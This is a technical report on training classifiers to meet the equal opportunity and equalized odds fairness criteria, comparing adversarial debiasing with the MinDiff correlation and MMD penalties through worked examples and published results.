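# Training classifiers for equal opportunity and equalized odds with MinDiff and adversarial penalties, and why this needs gradients

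## Error rates by group and the two fairness criteria

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will default and borrowers who will repay. Almost every classifier makes mistakes, and it can make them more often for one demographic group than another. Research on group fairness measures these differences and tries to reduce them. One method, which Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) named MinDiff in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, adds a penalty during training when the classifier's outputs differ between groups. Adversarial training, an older method with the same aim, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the classifier's output. Both methods normally rely on gradient descent, which some popular models, such as random forests, do not use for training.

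### Scores, thresholds and training

Most classifiers take the known facts about a case, the features X, and produce a score between 0 and 1, which is the predicted probability that the label Y is 1. A threshold then turns the score into a decision Ŷ, which is 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the scores are the true probabilities, a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest mistakes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that a developer who considers false alarms much worse than misses may want a higher threshold.

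Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, so that the scores fit examples with known labels. The primary loss measures how poorly they fit. It is usually cross-entropy, which for one example with score s equals −log(s) if the label is 1 and −log(1 − s) if the label is 0. For a person with label 1, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times, typically on small batches of examples. This procedure doesn't take groups into account, so a model can reach a low average loss and still concentrate its mistakes on a minority group.

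Deleting the group from the features does not solve the problem. As the *Classification* chapter explains, many features that each correlate only weakly with group membership can together predict it accurately. For example, a person's browsing history predicts their gender, even though any single website they visited correlates only weakly with it.

### The criteria and a worked example

From here on, label 1 is the adverse outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or breaking a site's rules, and Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier flags the person and something unwelcome follows. The sensitive attribute A is the person's group, 0 or 1. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with label 0 whom the classifier wrongly flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with label 1 whom it misses. For group a:

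FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

FNR = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

Three criteria compare the groups. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and whatever follows the vertical bar is held fixed.

- Demographic parity: Ŷ ⊥ A. The classifier flags the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y = 0. The FPR is the same in each group.
- Equalized odds: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Both the FPR and the FNR are the same in each group.

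Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they found demographic parity flawed on two counts. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the acceptance rates match. And if the groups really do default at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Equalized odds never does, since a perfect predictor has error rates of zero everywhere. (Other authors call equalized odds "separation" or "error rate balance".)

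Take two groups of 200 people, each with 100 people of label 0 and 100 of label 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, out of 100 with label 0 | 5 | 15 | |
| Missed, out of 100 with label 1 | 30 | 20 | |
| FPR | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| FNR | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Share flagged | 37.5% | 47.5% | 10 points |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 0 |

The classifier fails all three criteria. The demographic parity gap is 10 percentage points, because the classifier flags 75 people in group 0 and 95 in group 1. The equal opportunity gap is also 10 points as a difference in FPRs, or a factor of three as a ratio. Prost and colleagues use the difference in one experiment and the ratio in another, and the ratio makes a gap between small rates look much larger. The classifier fails equalized odds on both error rates, since group 1 gets more false alarms and fewer misses.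 Accuracy is the same for both groups, so a developer who compared only accuracy would not notice these gaps.

With small changes to the example, the classifier can meet one criterion and fail another. If it missed 40 people in group 1 instead of 20, it would flag 75 people in each group and satisfy demographic parity, but group 1 would now have both the higher FPR and the higher FNR. If instead only the FPR in group 1 changed, falling to 5%, equal opportunity would hold, but equalized odds would still fail because the FNRs would differ by 10 points.

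If the table came from a test sample, the 95% interval for the FPR gap would run from roughly 2 to 18 points, and the interval for the FNR gap would include zero. A gap can also arise because one group's test cases are harder to classify. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, studied a Google classifier that flags items for breaking a product policy. Among items that followed the policy, human raters more often judged those from the sensitive group to be borderline, so part of the FPR gap came from harder cases.

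People disagree about whether equal error rates are the right goal. When groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with label 1, the most accurate predictor will generally have different error rates for each group, and forcing them to match makes predictions worse for some group than they could be. The *Classification* chapter replies that error rates show who is harmed by mistakes, and that these may be people who are already at a disadvantage. Another objection is that the label may be biased. Tools that predict reoffending, for example, often use a future arrest as the label. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, equalizing error rates against that label doesn't remove the bias. I would consider this the more serious objection, except that it applies equally to ordinary training on the same labels.

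### Which outcome counts as positive

Papers use opposite conventions for label 1, so equal opportunity can easily look like two different criteria. Hardt and colleagues define it with label 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, and equalise the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR. Prost and colleagues assume that a score above the threshold brings an undesirable outcome, and they equalise the FPR. They add in a footnote that the criterion can also be framed as equal FNRs.

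The two definitions describe the same mistake with opposite label codings. If a bank turns down a woman who would repay her loan, she is a false negative when label 1 means "repays" and a false positive when it means "defaults". Hardt and colleagues use both codings in one paper. Default is the target variable in their introduction, but not defaulting is their example of label 1 when they define equal opportunity. The *Classification* chapter calls this inversion "a frequent source of terminological confusion".

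This report uses the convention of the MinDiff papers, in which label 1 is adverse and equal opportunity means equal FPRs. Exceptions are flagged where they occur. One exception is *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022), which applies MinDiff to people with label 1 and measures the gap in FNR. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, avoids choosing a convention by referring to how well a model predicts the "preferred label".

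However the labels are coded, equal opportunity concerns the error that denies people the better outcome. Which error that is depends on how the classifier is used as well as on the label. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that some risk scores for offenders are used to direct support to those at high risk. In that case being flagged is a benefit, and the harmful error is failing to flag someone who is at high risk.

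### Equal decisions and equal score distributions

Every rate in the table is measured at one threshold. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 a classifier flags 10 of the 100 people with label 0 in each group, so equal opportunity holds. The ten people flagged in group 0 all score 0.55, and the ten in group 1 all score 0.9. At a threshold of 0.6, the FPR is 0% in group 0 and 10% in group 1, so equal opportunity no longer holds.

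Hardt and colleagues therefore define equalized odds for scores as well as for decisions. A score S satisfies equalized odds if S ⊥ A | Y, meaning that among people with the same label, scores have the same distribution in both groups. Error rates are then equal at every threshold, because the FPR at threshold t is the share of label-0 scores above t. For equal opportunity, it is enough that the distributions match among people with label 0. Applying a single threshold to a score generally violates group criteria, as Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, but it preserves equalized odds when the score already satisfies it.

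Matching the groups' average scores does not guarantee equal FPRs. If everyone with label 0 in group 0 scores 0.3, while 30% of those with label 0 in group 1 score 1 and the rest score 0, both averages are 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the FPRs are 0% for group 0 and 30% for group 1.

A developer who uses one fixed threshold doesn't need the groups' score distributions to be equal, and requiring this may reduce accuracy. Equal distributions are more useful when the threshold changes. In one of the systems that Prost and colleagues describe, the threshold is set to achieve a fixed recall (the share of people with label 1 whom the classifier correctly identifies), so it can change each time the team retrains the model.

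Equalized odds generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Calibration means that among people with a score of 0.6, for example, 60% in each group really have label 1. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration within groups and equal average scores for people with the same label can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Chouldechova's data on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, illustrate the size of the conflict. The base rates were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants, so if a flag meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups and the FNRs matched, the FPR would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Equal opportunity is easier to reconcile with calibration. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017),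 in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that calibrated scores can still satisfy one equal-error condition, measured on average scores, but that no method does better than replacing the scores of randomly chosen people with their group's average.

### Three places to intervene

A developer who finds unequal error rates can act at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, such as by giving some examples more weight. In-processing changes the training process by adding a term to the loss or a constraint on the solution. Post-processing keeps the trained model but changes its outputs or the rule that turns them into decisions, such as by setting a separate threshold for each group. In-processing is the most studied of the three. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covered 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing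 and 56 used post-processing, with some in more than one category.

The choice of method often depends on access to the data and the model. Pre-processing is useful when someone has the training data but not necessarily the model, according to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), another survey. Post-processing works on any model, including one a company has bought and cannot retrain. In-processing can give the best accuracy for a given level of fairness, because training takes both into account at once. But it requires the raw data and control of the training pipeline, and a given method typically works only for certain kinds of model.

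Separate thresholds require the system to know each person's group when it makes a decision. In the product that Beutel and colleagues studied, only a small number of users had shared their demographics. The team could use this information in training and offline tests, but could not set thresholds by group because most new cases came without it. In-processing still works in this situation, because the penalty uses the group label only during training, and the finished model scores everyone from the ordinary features. Some training examples can lack the label too. Prost and colleagues assume that the developer knows the group for only a fraction of the training examples, and for nobody at prediction time. Pre-processing that only reweights the training data also doesn't need the group at prediction time, but it affects the error rates indirectly, through the effect of the new weights on the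 trained model.

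## Training against an adversary that guesses the group

If scores and group membership are independent among people with the same label, knowing a person's score doesn't help in guessing their group. Adversarial training therefore trains a second model, the adversary, to guess the group from the output of the classifier, here called the predictor, and penalises the predictor when the guesses are good. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea of training two networks with opposed goals to generate realistic images. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) adapted the idea to make a classifier's scores independent of a chosen variable, with particle physics as the main application.

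### The objective and the training loop

Let θ be the predictor's parameters and s the score it gives a person. The adversary has its own parameters φ. It takes s as input and outputs q, its estimate of the probability that the person belongs to group 1. Its loss L_A is cross-entropy, as for the predictor, but with q in place of the score and the group in place of the label. With L_P for the primary loss and λ for the penalty weight, the objective is:

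min over θ, max over φ: L_P(θ) − λ L_A(θ, φ)

Because L_A has a minus sign, maximising over φ makes L_A as small as possible, which gives the best adversary against the current predictor. Minimising over θ lowers the primary loss and raises the adversary's loss. Training alternates between the two:

1. The predictor scores a small batch of examples.
2. The adversary outputs a group probability for each example.
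3. With θ fixed, a gradient step changes φ to lower L_A. Louppe and colleagues repeat steps 1 to 3 several times before moving on.
4. With φ fixed, a gradient step changes θ to lower L_P − λL_A.

Gradients pass from the adversary to the predictor in step 4. By the chain rule, the effect of a predictor parameter on the adversary's loss is a sum over the people in the batch:

∂L_A/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L_A/∂sᵢ) × (∂sᵢ/∂θ)

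The first factor, multiplied by −λ, is the score gradient. It comes from the adversary and measures how the penalty changes when person i's score changes slightly. The second factor is the parameter gradient. It comes from the predictor and measures how that score changes when the parameter changes slightly.

Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression with a slope of 4, so higher scores point to group 1. Two people, one from each group, have the same score, which gives q = 0.7. For the person in group 1, ∂L_A/∂s is −4 × 0.3 = −1.2. For the person in group 0, it is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. The predictor's update raises L_A, so the penalty pushes the score of the person in group 1 down and the score of the person in group 0 up.

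The method fails if either factor is missing. A thresholded decision, for instance, jumps from 0 to 1 at one point and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, therefore give the adversary the predictor's output before any threshold. They describe the method as applicable to any predictor trained with gradients. The adversary doesn't have to be a neural network either, as Louppe and colleagues point out, but it must be differentiable. (Developers can also train gradient-boosted trees against an adversary, with some changes to the procedure.)

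### What the adversary receives for each criterion

The same loop can target any of the three criteria. Only the adversary's input and training examples change.

| Criterion | Adversary's input | Adversary's training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Score | All |
| Equalized odds | Score and true label | All |
| Equal opportunity | Score | Only those with label 0 |

For equalized odds, the adversary is given the true label as well as the score, because the label itself reveals something about the group when base rates differ. In the census data that Zhang and colleagues used, 30% of the men in the test set earned more than $50,000 a year, against 11% of the women. An adversary given only the score could therefore use even a perfect predictor of income to help guess a person's sex. An adversary that also has the true label gains nothing from a perfect predictor, so the penalty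 applies only to what the score reveals about sex beyond what the label already does.

For equal opportunity, restricting which examples the adversary trains on is enough. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this on the same census data in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*. Training the adversary only on high earners did most to equalise the error rate among high earners, and training it only on low earners did most for low earners.

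### Why the adversary's loss measures dependence

The argument for equalized odds has two steps. Let p(a | s, y) be the true share of group a among people with score s and label y. For any adversary q, the average log loss splits into two parts:

average L_A = H(A | S, Y) + average KL(p ‖ q)

H(A | S, Y) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the group given the score and label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. An adversary with unlimited capacity and data can match the true probabilities, so the lowest loss it can reach is H(A | S, Y).

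Second, knowing the score cannot increase uncertainty about the group on average. So H(A | S, Y) ≤ H(A | Y), with equality exactly when A ⊥ S | Y, which is equalized odds for scores. A predictor that raises the best adversary's loss to this maximum therefore has equal error rates across groups at every threshold. The same reasoning covers demographic parity, where the maximum is H(A), and equal opportunity, where it is H(A | Y = 0).

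An adversary can do barely better than chance even when one group's FPR is three times the other's. In the previous section's worked example, the FPRs are 5% and 15%. Among people with label 0, the adversary's best loss is log 2, or about 0.693, without the decisions and about 0.679 with them, a drop of only 2%. The best possible guesser is right 55% of the time with the decisions, compared with 50% without them.

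Reaching the ceiling may also require a loss of accuracy. Louppe and colleagues show that a predictor can be both as accurate as possible and independent of the group only if some optimal classifier is already independent of it. Otherwise, λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence.

### Weak and undertrained adversaries

A real adversary's loss includes the KL term, so it can be high either because the scores carry no information about the group or because this adversary has not learned to use the information they carry. The predictor's update raises L_A in whichever of these two ways is easier.

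In the earlier case of equal average scores, everyone with label 0 scores 0.3 in group 0 and either 0 or 1 in group 1. The best logistic regression for guessing the group from the score has a slope of zero and does no better than chance. Its loss is at the ceiling, even though the FPRs are 0% and 30%. A more flexible adversary would identify everyone's group without error. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that defeating a linear adversary guarantees only that the output has no linear relationship with the group once the label is known.

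Even an adversary with enough capacity can miss group information that remains in the representation. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary guessed the author's race, inferred from dialect, from the network's internal representation. The data were balanced, so chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. The researchers then froze the representation and trained a new network with the same architecture as the adversary on the same examples, and it reached 56.0%. When the representation came from a network trained without an adversary, the figure was 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed a bit more than half of the usable information. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped to some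 extent, but none removed all of it.

A leak of this kind shows that later layers could treat the groups differently, but not that they do. Still, the adversary's accuracy during training is poor evidence of fairness. Developers should measure the error rates directly, or train a new adversary on the finished model.

### The projection rule and its results on census data

Zhang and colleagues changed how the predictor combines the two gradients. Write g for the gradient of the primary loss and h for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's parameters. The predictor moves a small step against this direction:

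g − proj_h(g) − αh

Here proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h, and α is a tunable weight. The last term raises the adversary's loss. The middle term keeps the update from helping the adversary when lowering the primary loss would do so and the last term is too weak to cancel the effect.

For example, let g = (1, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Without the projection, the direction is (0.5, 1), and a step of size η against it lowers the adversary's loss by about 0.5η, so the group becomes easier to guess. With the projection, the direction is (−0.5, 1), and a step of the same size raises the adversary's loss by 0.5η. The primary loss still falls, but by 0.5η instead of 1.5η.

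The projection removes the part of g along h whichever way it points, so it also discards moves that would have both improved accuracy and weakened the adversary. The remaining part of g is at right angles to h, so the two can never cancel. Training on the ordinary objective can stop where g = λh, but this rule stops only where both gradients are zero. So α doesn't set a compromise between accuracy and fairness the way λ does.

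Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on the UCI Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, aiming for equalized odds between men and women. Label 1 here is the higher income, an exception to the convention that label 1 is adverse.

| | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
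| FPR, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| FNR, women | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| FNR, men | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy, everyone | 86.0% | 84.5% |

The FPR gap shrank from 6.7 points to 0.5, and the FNR gap from 8.3 points to 1.1. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant. But the test set had only 590 women with high incomes, so the data are also compatible with an FNR gap of about 5 points. The paper reports only one model trained each way, so we can't tell how much results vary between runs.

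The gaps narrowed mostly because the lower error rate rose. Women's FPR more than doubled, and men's FNR rose to nearly the women's level. According to the paper's confusion matrices, the adversarially trained model made 249 more mistakes than the ordinary one, and 191 of those extra mistakes were about women, who were a third of the test set. Overall accuracy fell by 1.5 points, but it fell from 92.9% to 89.4% for women and only from 82.6% to 82.1% for men.

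### Adversaries on a hidden layer

In their 2017 paper, Beutel and colleagues attached the adversary to a hidden layer of the network instead of the score. They also replaced the alternating steps with a single pass, using a component that later papers call a gradient reversal layer. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) credits the layer to Ganin and colleagues and describes how it works. The layer passes the hidden values h to the adversary unchanged in the forward direction and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward direction. The developer can then minimise L_P + L_A. The adversary receives its ordinary gradient and improves, while the layers below receive the reversed gradient and make the group harder to guess. The adversary's gradient reaches the predictor through the reversal layer, and without the reversal,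 minimising the sum would train the network to reveal the group.

In most of the 2017 experiments, training the adversary on only 500 examples with known group membership, or 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on the fairness measures.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, gave a reason to prefer the hidden layer. They replaced cross-entropy with an objective that averages the adversary's success within each group, partly because cross-entropy can misdirect the adversary when one group is much larger. For equal opportunity, the objective is the share of group 0 that the adversary guesses correctly, plus the same share for group 1, minus 1. In the worked example, an adversary that guesses "group 1" for everyone flagged and "group 0" for everyone else guesses correctly for 95% of group 0 and 15% of group 1.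 The objective is 0.95 + 0.15 − 1 = 0.10, which equals the FPR gap.

The best adversary does at least as well as this simple one, so its objective is an upper bound on the gap. The bound holds for every classifier built on the same hidden layer, because an adversary with access to that layer could copy any of them. For equalized odds, the adversary also needs the label, and the bound is on the sum of the two gaps. *FairITR* (2026), on rules for choosing medical treatments, relies on the related fact that if the hidden layer is independent of the group, so is anything computed from it.

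The advantage is clearest when other people will reuse the representation. Madras and colleagues trained one on health insurance data, with patients' age group as the sensitive attribute, and then built ordinary classifiers on it for ten new prediction tasks. Of the five methods compared, theirs had the smallest equalized-odds gap on seven tasks. An adversary with access only to the output did about as well as a conventional fairness penalty. This fits another of their results, that training against an optimal adversary with access only to the decisions amounts to adding the gap itself to the loss. Their representation still revealed a little about age group. A separate network predicted it with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

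For a developer who needs a single classifier with equal error rates, I think the adversary fits more naturally on the output than on a hidden layer. The entropy argument needs only the score, as Louppe and colleagues emphasise. Independence of a whole hidden layer is a stronger condition, and the 2017 paper warns that enforcing it exactly may harm accuracy.

### Why training is unstable

The entropy argument identifies the solution but doesn't show that gradient steps reach it. They can fail to do so even in a simple game where one player controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, every round multiplies the distance of (x, y) from the solution by √(1 + η²), so the point spirals outwards. If they take turns, it circles the solution indefinitely. In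 adversarial training too, each update to one model changes the problem the other is solving.

Louppe and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence when the adversary takes a finite number of steps per round. Zhang and colleagues assume in their proof that both models converge. They also make an assumption about the shape of the adversary's loss, which they concede most neural networks don't satisfy. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), on recommender systems, states that conditional adversarial training "converges to a stable equilibrium", but its optimal-adversary argument describes that equilibrium without showing that training reaches it.

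These difficulties are common in practice. Zhang and colleagues call the method "often touchy", because the wrong settings make it diverge quickly. Their own models at first ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and they had to increase α steadily during training while shrinking the step size. When Elazar and Goldberg raised the penalty weight above 5, accuracy on the main task never rose above chance. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) ran adversarial training with 100 random seeds on an artificial problem with a known solution that hides the group completely and loses almost no accuracy. Training rarely found a representation that hid the group. They were proposing a rival method, but the test seems fair because the solution existed.

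*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods built on 45,079 training runs, provides the broadest evidence. For most methods, a larger penalty weight reliably gave a fairer model. With an adversary on the predictions, results were scattered and the weight gave little control, even with gradient reversal to steady training. However, the hidden-layer method of Madras and colleagues had the most stable fairness measurements during training of all the methods tested. Training against an adversary can therefore be stable, but this depends heavily on the details of the design.

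Recent results are just as mixed. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a comparison of fairness methods, adversarial training on the Adult data cut the demographic parity gap between the sexes from 18.1 points to 4.8 but widened the equal opportunity gap from 9.6 points to 21.8. An adversary without access to the label could produce this pattern, but that would not explain the results on the COMPAS data, where both gaps widened. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial debiasing brought the ratio of the groups' favourable outcome rates to within 4% of parity on three datasets, with narrow confidence intervals. That ratio measures demographic parity, so it gives little information about error rates.

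Researchers use several techniques to stabilize the training. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) keeps the reversal coefficient at zero for the first five passes through the data, then raises it gradually so that the predictor learns its main task first. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the adversary a learning rate five times that of the network it is attached to, which should help it keep up. The 2017 paper by Beutel and colleagues found that training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women made results vary much less over ten runs and improved fairness, but lowered accuracy. All of these techniques add settings to tune. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) notes that too low an adversary weight fails to remove the bias, while the earlier experiments show that too high a weight can ruin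 the predictor. When Beutel and colleagues applied adversarial training to a Google product in 2019, they found it effective but sometimes unstable and hard to train reliably, and they looked for a penalty that needed no second model.

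## The MinDiff penalty: from correlation to matched score distributions

Beutel and colleagues penalized the correlation between scores and group membership among people with label 0, which takes only a short calculation on each batch. Google researchers later named the approach MinDiff and replaced correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples that can detect any difference between their distributions. In *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, Prost and Beutel (2020) report that the instability of adversarial training had slowed the product teams that used it and discouraged new teams from adopting it.

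### The correlation penalty

The training loss is the primary loss plus a weighted penalty:

L_P + λ |Corr|

Corr = average of (sᵢ − s̄)(Aᵢ − Ā), divided by σ_s σ_A

The bars mark averages and σ stands for a standard deviation. All of them cover only the people with label 0 in the current batch, which is why the penalty aims at equal opportunity. The absolute value makes the penalty the same whichever group scores higher. (The formula as printed multiplies two separate sums of deviations, each of which is always zero. It must be a misprint for the ordinary Pearson correlation given here.)

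Because A has only two values, the formula simplifies. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the two groups' average scores and p is the share of people in group 1, then:

Corr = (μ₁ − μ₀) × √(p(1 − p)) / σ_s

For example, suppose there are four people with label 0. The two in group 0 score 0.1 and 0.2, and the two in group 1 score 0.2 and 0.4. The group averages are 0.15 and 0.30, σ_s is about 0.109, and the correlation is about 0.69.

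### Results in a Google product

The policy classifier described earlier predicts how human reviewers would rate an item. Beutel and colleagues compared the FPR of each of two sensitive groups with the FPR of everyone outside that group. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

| Model | Group 1 FPR ratio | Group 2 FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, plain ratio | 5.3 | 2.18 |
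| Linear model, adjusted for difficulty | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 |
| Network with adversary for Group 1 | 1.04 | not reported |
| Network with correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Network with correlation penalties for both | not reported | 1.11 |

The linear model has two ratios per group because the researchers used two metrics. The plain ratio divides one FPR by the other, over items sampled in proportion to their use. The adjusted metric (conditional equality of opportunity) computes FPRs within bands of the reviewers' average rating and then averages across the bands, so it compares items that reviewers found about equally borderline. The researchers don't label the lower pair, 2.62 and 1.76, but these are almost certainly the adjusted ratios, because a footnote to that metric's definition states that its ratios use average FPRs. The later figures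 start from that pair, so comparing the final 1.05 with 5.3 would count a change of metric as an improvement in the classifier.

Before any fairness penalty was added, replacing the linear model with a network that had one hidden layer lowered Group 1's ratio from 2.62 to 1.44, about three-quarters of the total fall. The adversary and the correlation penalty then did equally well, lowering it to 1.04 and 1.05. The argument for the correlation penalty is therefore that it makes training more stable, and the evidence for this is the researchers' own experience. They report that removing the adversary made training much more stable, but not how often training failed with either method.

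The adversary lowered both Group 1's FPR and its ratio. Group 2's FPR, however, rose when the network replaced the linear model, and Beutel and colleagues found that adding both penalties didn't bring it down. Since the ratio still fell to 1.11, the FPR of people outside Group 2 must have risen. (The paper gives the network's ratio for Group 2 as 1.25 in one place and 1.37 in another, without explanation, but both are above 1.11.) The researchers regard the result for Group 2 as a shortcoming and call for work on accuracy for such groups as well as on the gap.

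### What zero correlation leaves unequal

Suppose each group has two people with label 0. In group 0 both score 0.5, and in group 1 they score 0.1 and 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the correlation between score and group is zero, and so is the penalty. At a threshold of 0.6, however, the FPR is 0% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

Google's researchers have overstated what the correlation penalty does. Prost and colleagues suggest that it matches the mean and variance of the two groups' scores, and Prost and Beutel repeat the point. The simplified formula shows that zero correlation equates only the means. Its only measure of spread, σ_s, describes both groups pooled together. In the example, the variance is 0 in group 0 and 0.16 in group 1. TensorFlow's documentation goes further and guarantees that the penalty is zero only if the two distributions are indistinguishable, which the same example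 disproves. A developer who relied on that guarantee could wrongly conclude from a near-zero penalty that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity.

The correlation penalty can also push a score in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 against 0.2 and 0.4, raising the 0.4 to 0.41 lowers the correlation from 0.688 to 0.686, because the pooled spread grows proportionally faster than the difference in means. Gradient descent on the penalty would therefore raise the highest score in the group that already scores higher. With groups of equal size, this happens to any score in the higher-scoring group that is more than σ_s/Corr above the overall average. At a correlation of 0.2, the threshold is five standard deviations, so this should be rare unless almost everyone scores near zero and a few people score high, as can happen with scores for rare policy violations.

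### Comparing whole distributions

Prost and colleagues kept the structure of the loss and changed the measure of dependence. Let x₁ to x_m be the scores of people with label 0 in group 0, and y₁ to y_n those of people with label 0 in group 1. The loss is L_P + λ MMD², where:

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The kernel k measures how similar two scores are. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²), is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the kernel width l. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups have the same score distribution, the three averages are equal and the formula gives zero.

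For the scores 0.1 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.2 and 0.4 in group 1, the calculation gives:

| | l = 0.1 | l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within group 0 | 0.684 | 0.980 |
| Average similarity within group 1 | 0.509 | 0.926 |
| Twice the average similarity between groups | 0.693 | 1.755 |
| MMD² | 0.500 | 0.151 |

Prost and colleagues label this formula "MMD", but it is the squared distance. Their source, *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2008), takes the square root, which would give 0.707 and 0.389 here. The difference matters when copying a penalty weight from one implementation to another. The gradient of the squared version also shrinks as the distributions get closer.

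The within-group averages include each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1. This biases the estimate upwards, so two small samples from the same distribution will usually have a positive MMD². Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased version that leaves out these self-comparisons.

MMD detects the case that correlation missed. For the scores 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.1 and 0.9, MMD² is 1.50 at l = 0.1 and 0.48 at l = 0.5. Gretton and colleagues proved that, with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel and values in a bounded range, the population MMD is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical. (The Laplace kernel uses the distance between two scores where the Gaussian uses its square.) They illustrate this with a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. MMD can distinguish these two distributions, while a penalty that matched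 only means and variances could not.

### An adversary with a closed-form solution

MMD can also be seen as adversarial training in which a formula supplies the best possible adversary. The adversary chooses a function f that assigns a number to each score, and its success is the average of f in group 1 minus the average of f in group 0. The objective of Madras and colleagues has the same form, with f equal to 1 when the adversary predicts group 1 and 0 when it predicts group 0.

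Without a bound on f, the adversary could do arbitrarily better just by multiplying f by a larger constant. Gretton and colleagues therefore restrict f to weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(s) = Σ cᵢ k(s, zᵢ), whose squared size Σ cᵢcⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) is at most 1. These functions, together with the limits of sequences of them, form the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A function that changes sharply over a distance much shorter than l needs large weights of opposite sign, which make its squared size large, so in practice the bound restricts the adversary to smooth functions.

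Three steps lead to the best one:

1. In this space, the value f(s) equals the inner product of f with the bump k(s, ·) centred on s.
2. The adversary's success is therefore the inner product of f with w, where w(s) is the average similarity of s to group 1's scores minus its average similarity to group 0's scores.
3. Among functions of size at most 1, this inner product is largest when f points in the same direction as w. The best f is w divided by its own size, and its success is the size of w.

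Expanding the squared norm of w gives the three averages in the MMD formula. Gretton and colleagues call the best f the witness function. In the four-person example, the score of 0.2 occurs once in each group and cancels, which leaves w(s) = ½[k(s, 0.4) − k(s, 0.1)]. This function is positive near 0.4 and negative near 0.1, so a high w(s) suggests that the score s came from group 1.

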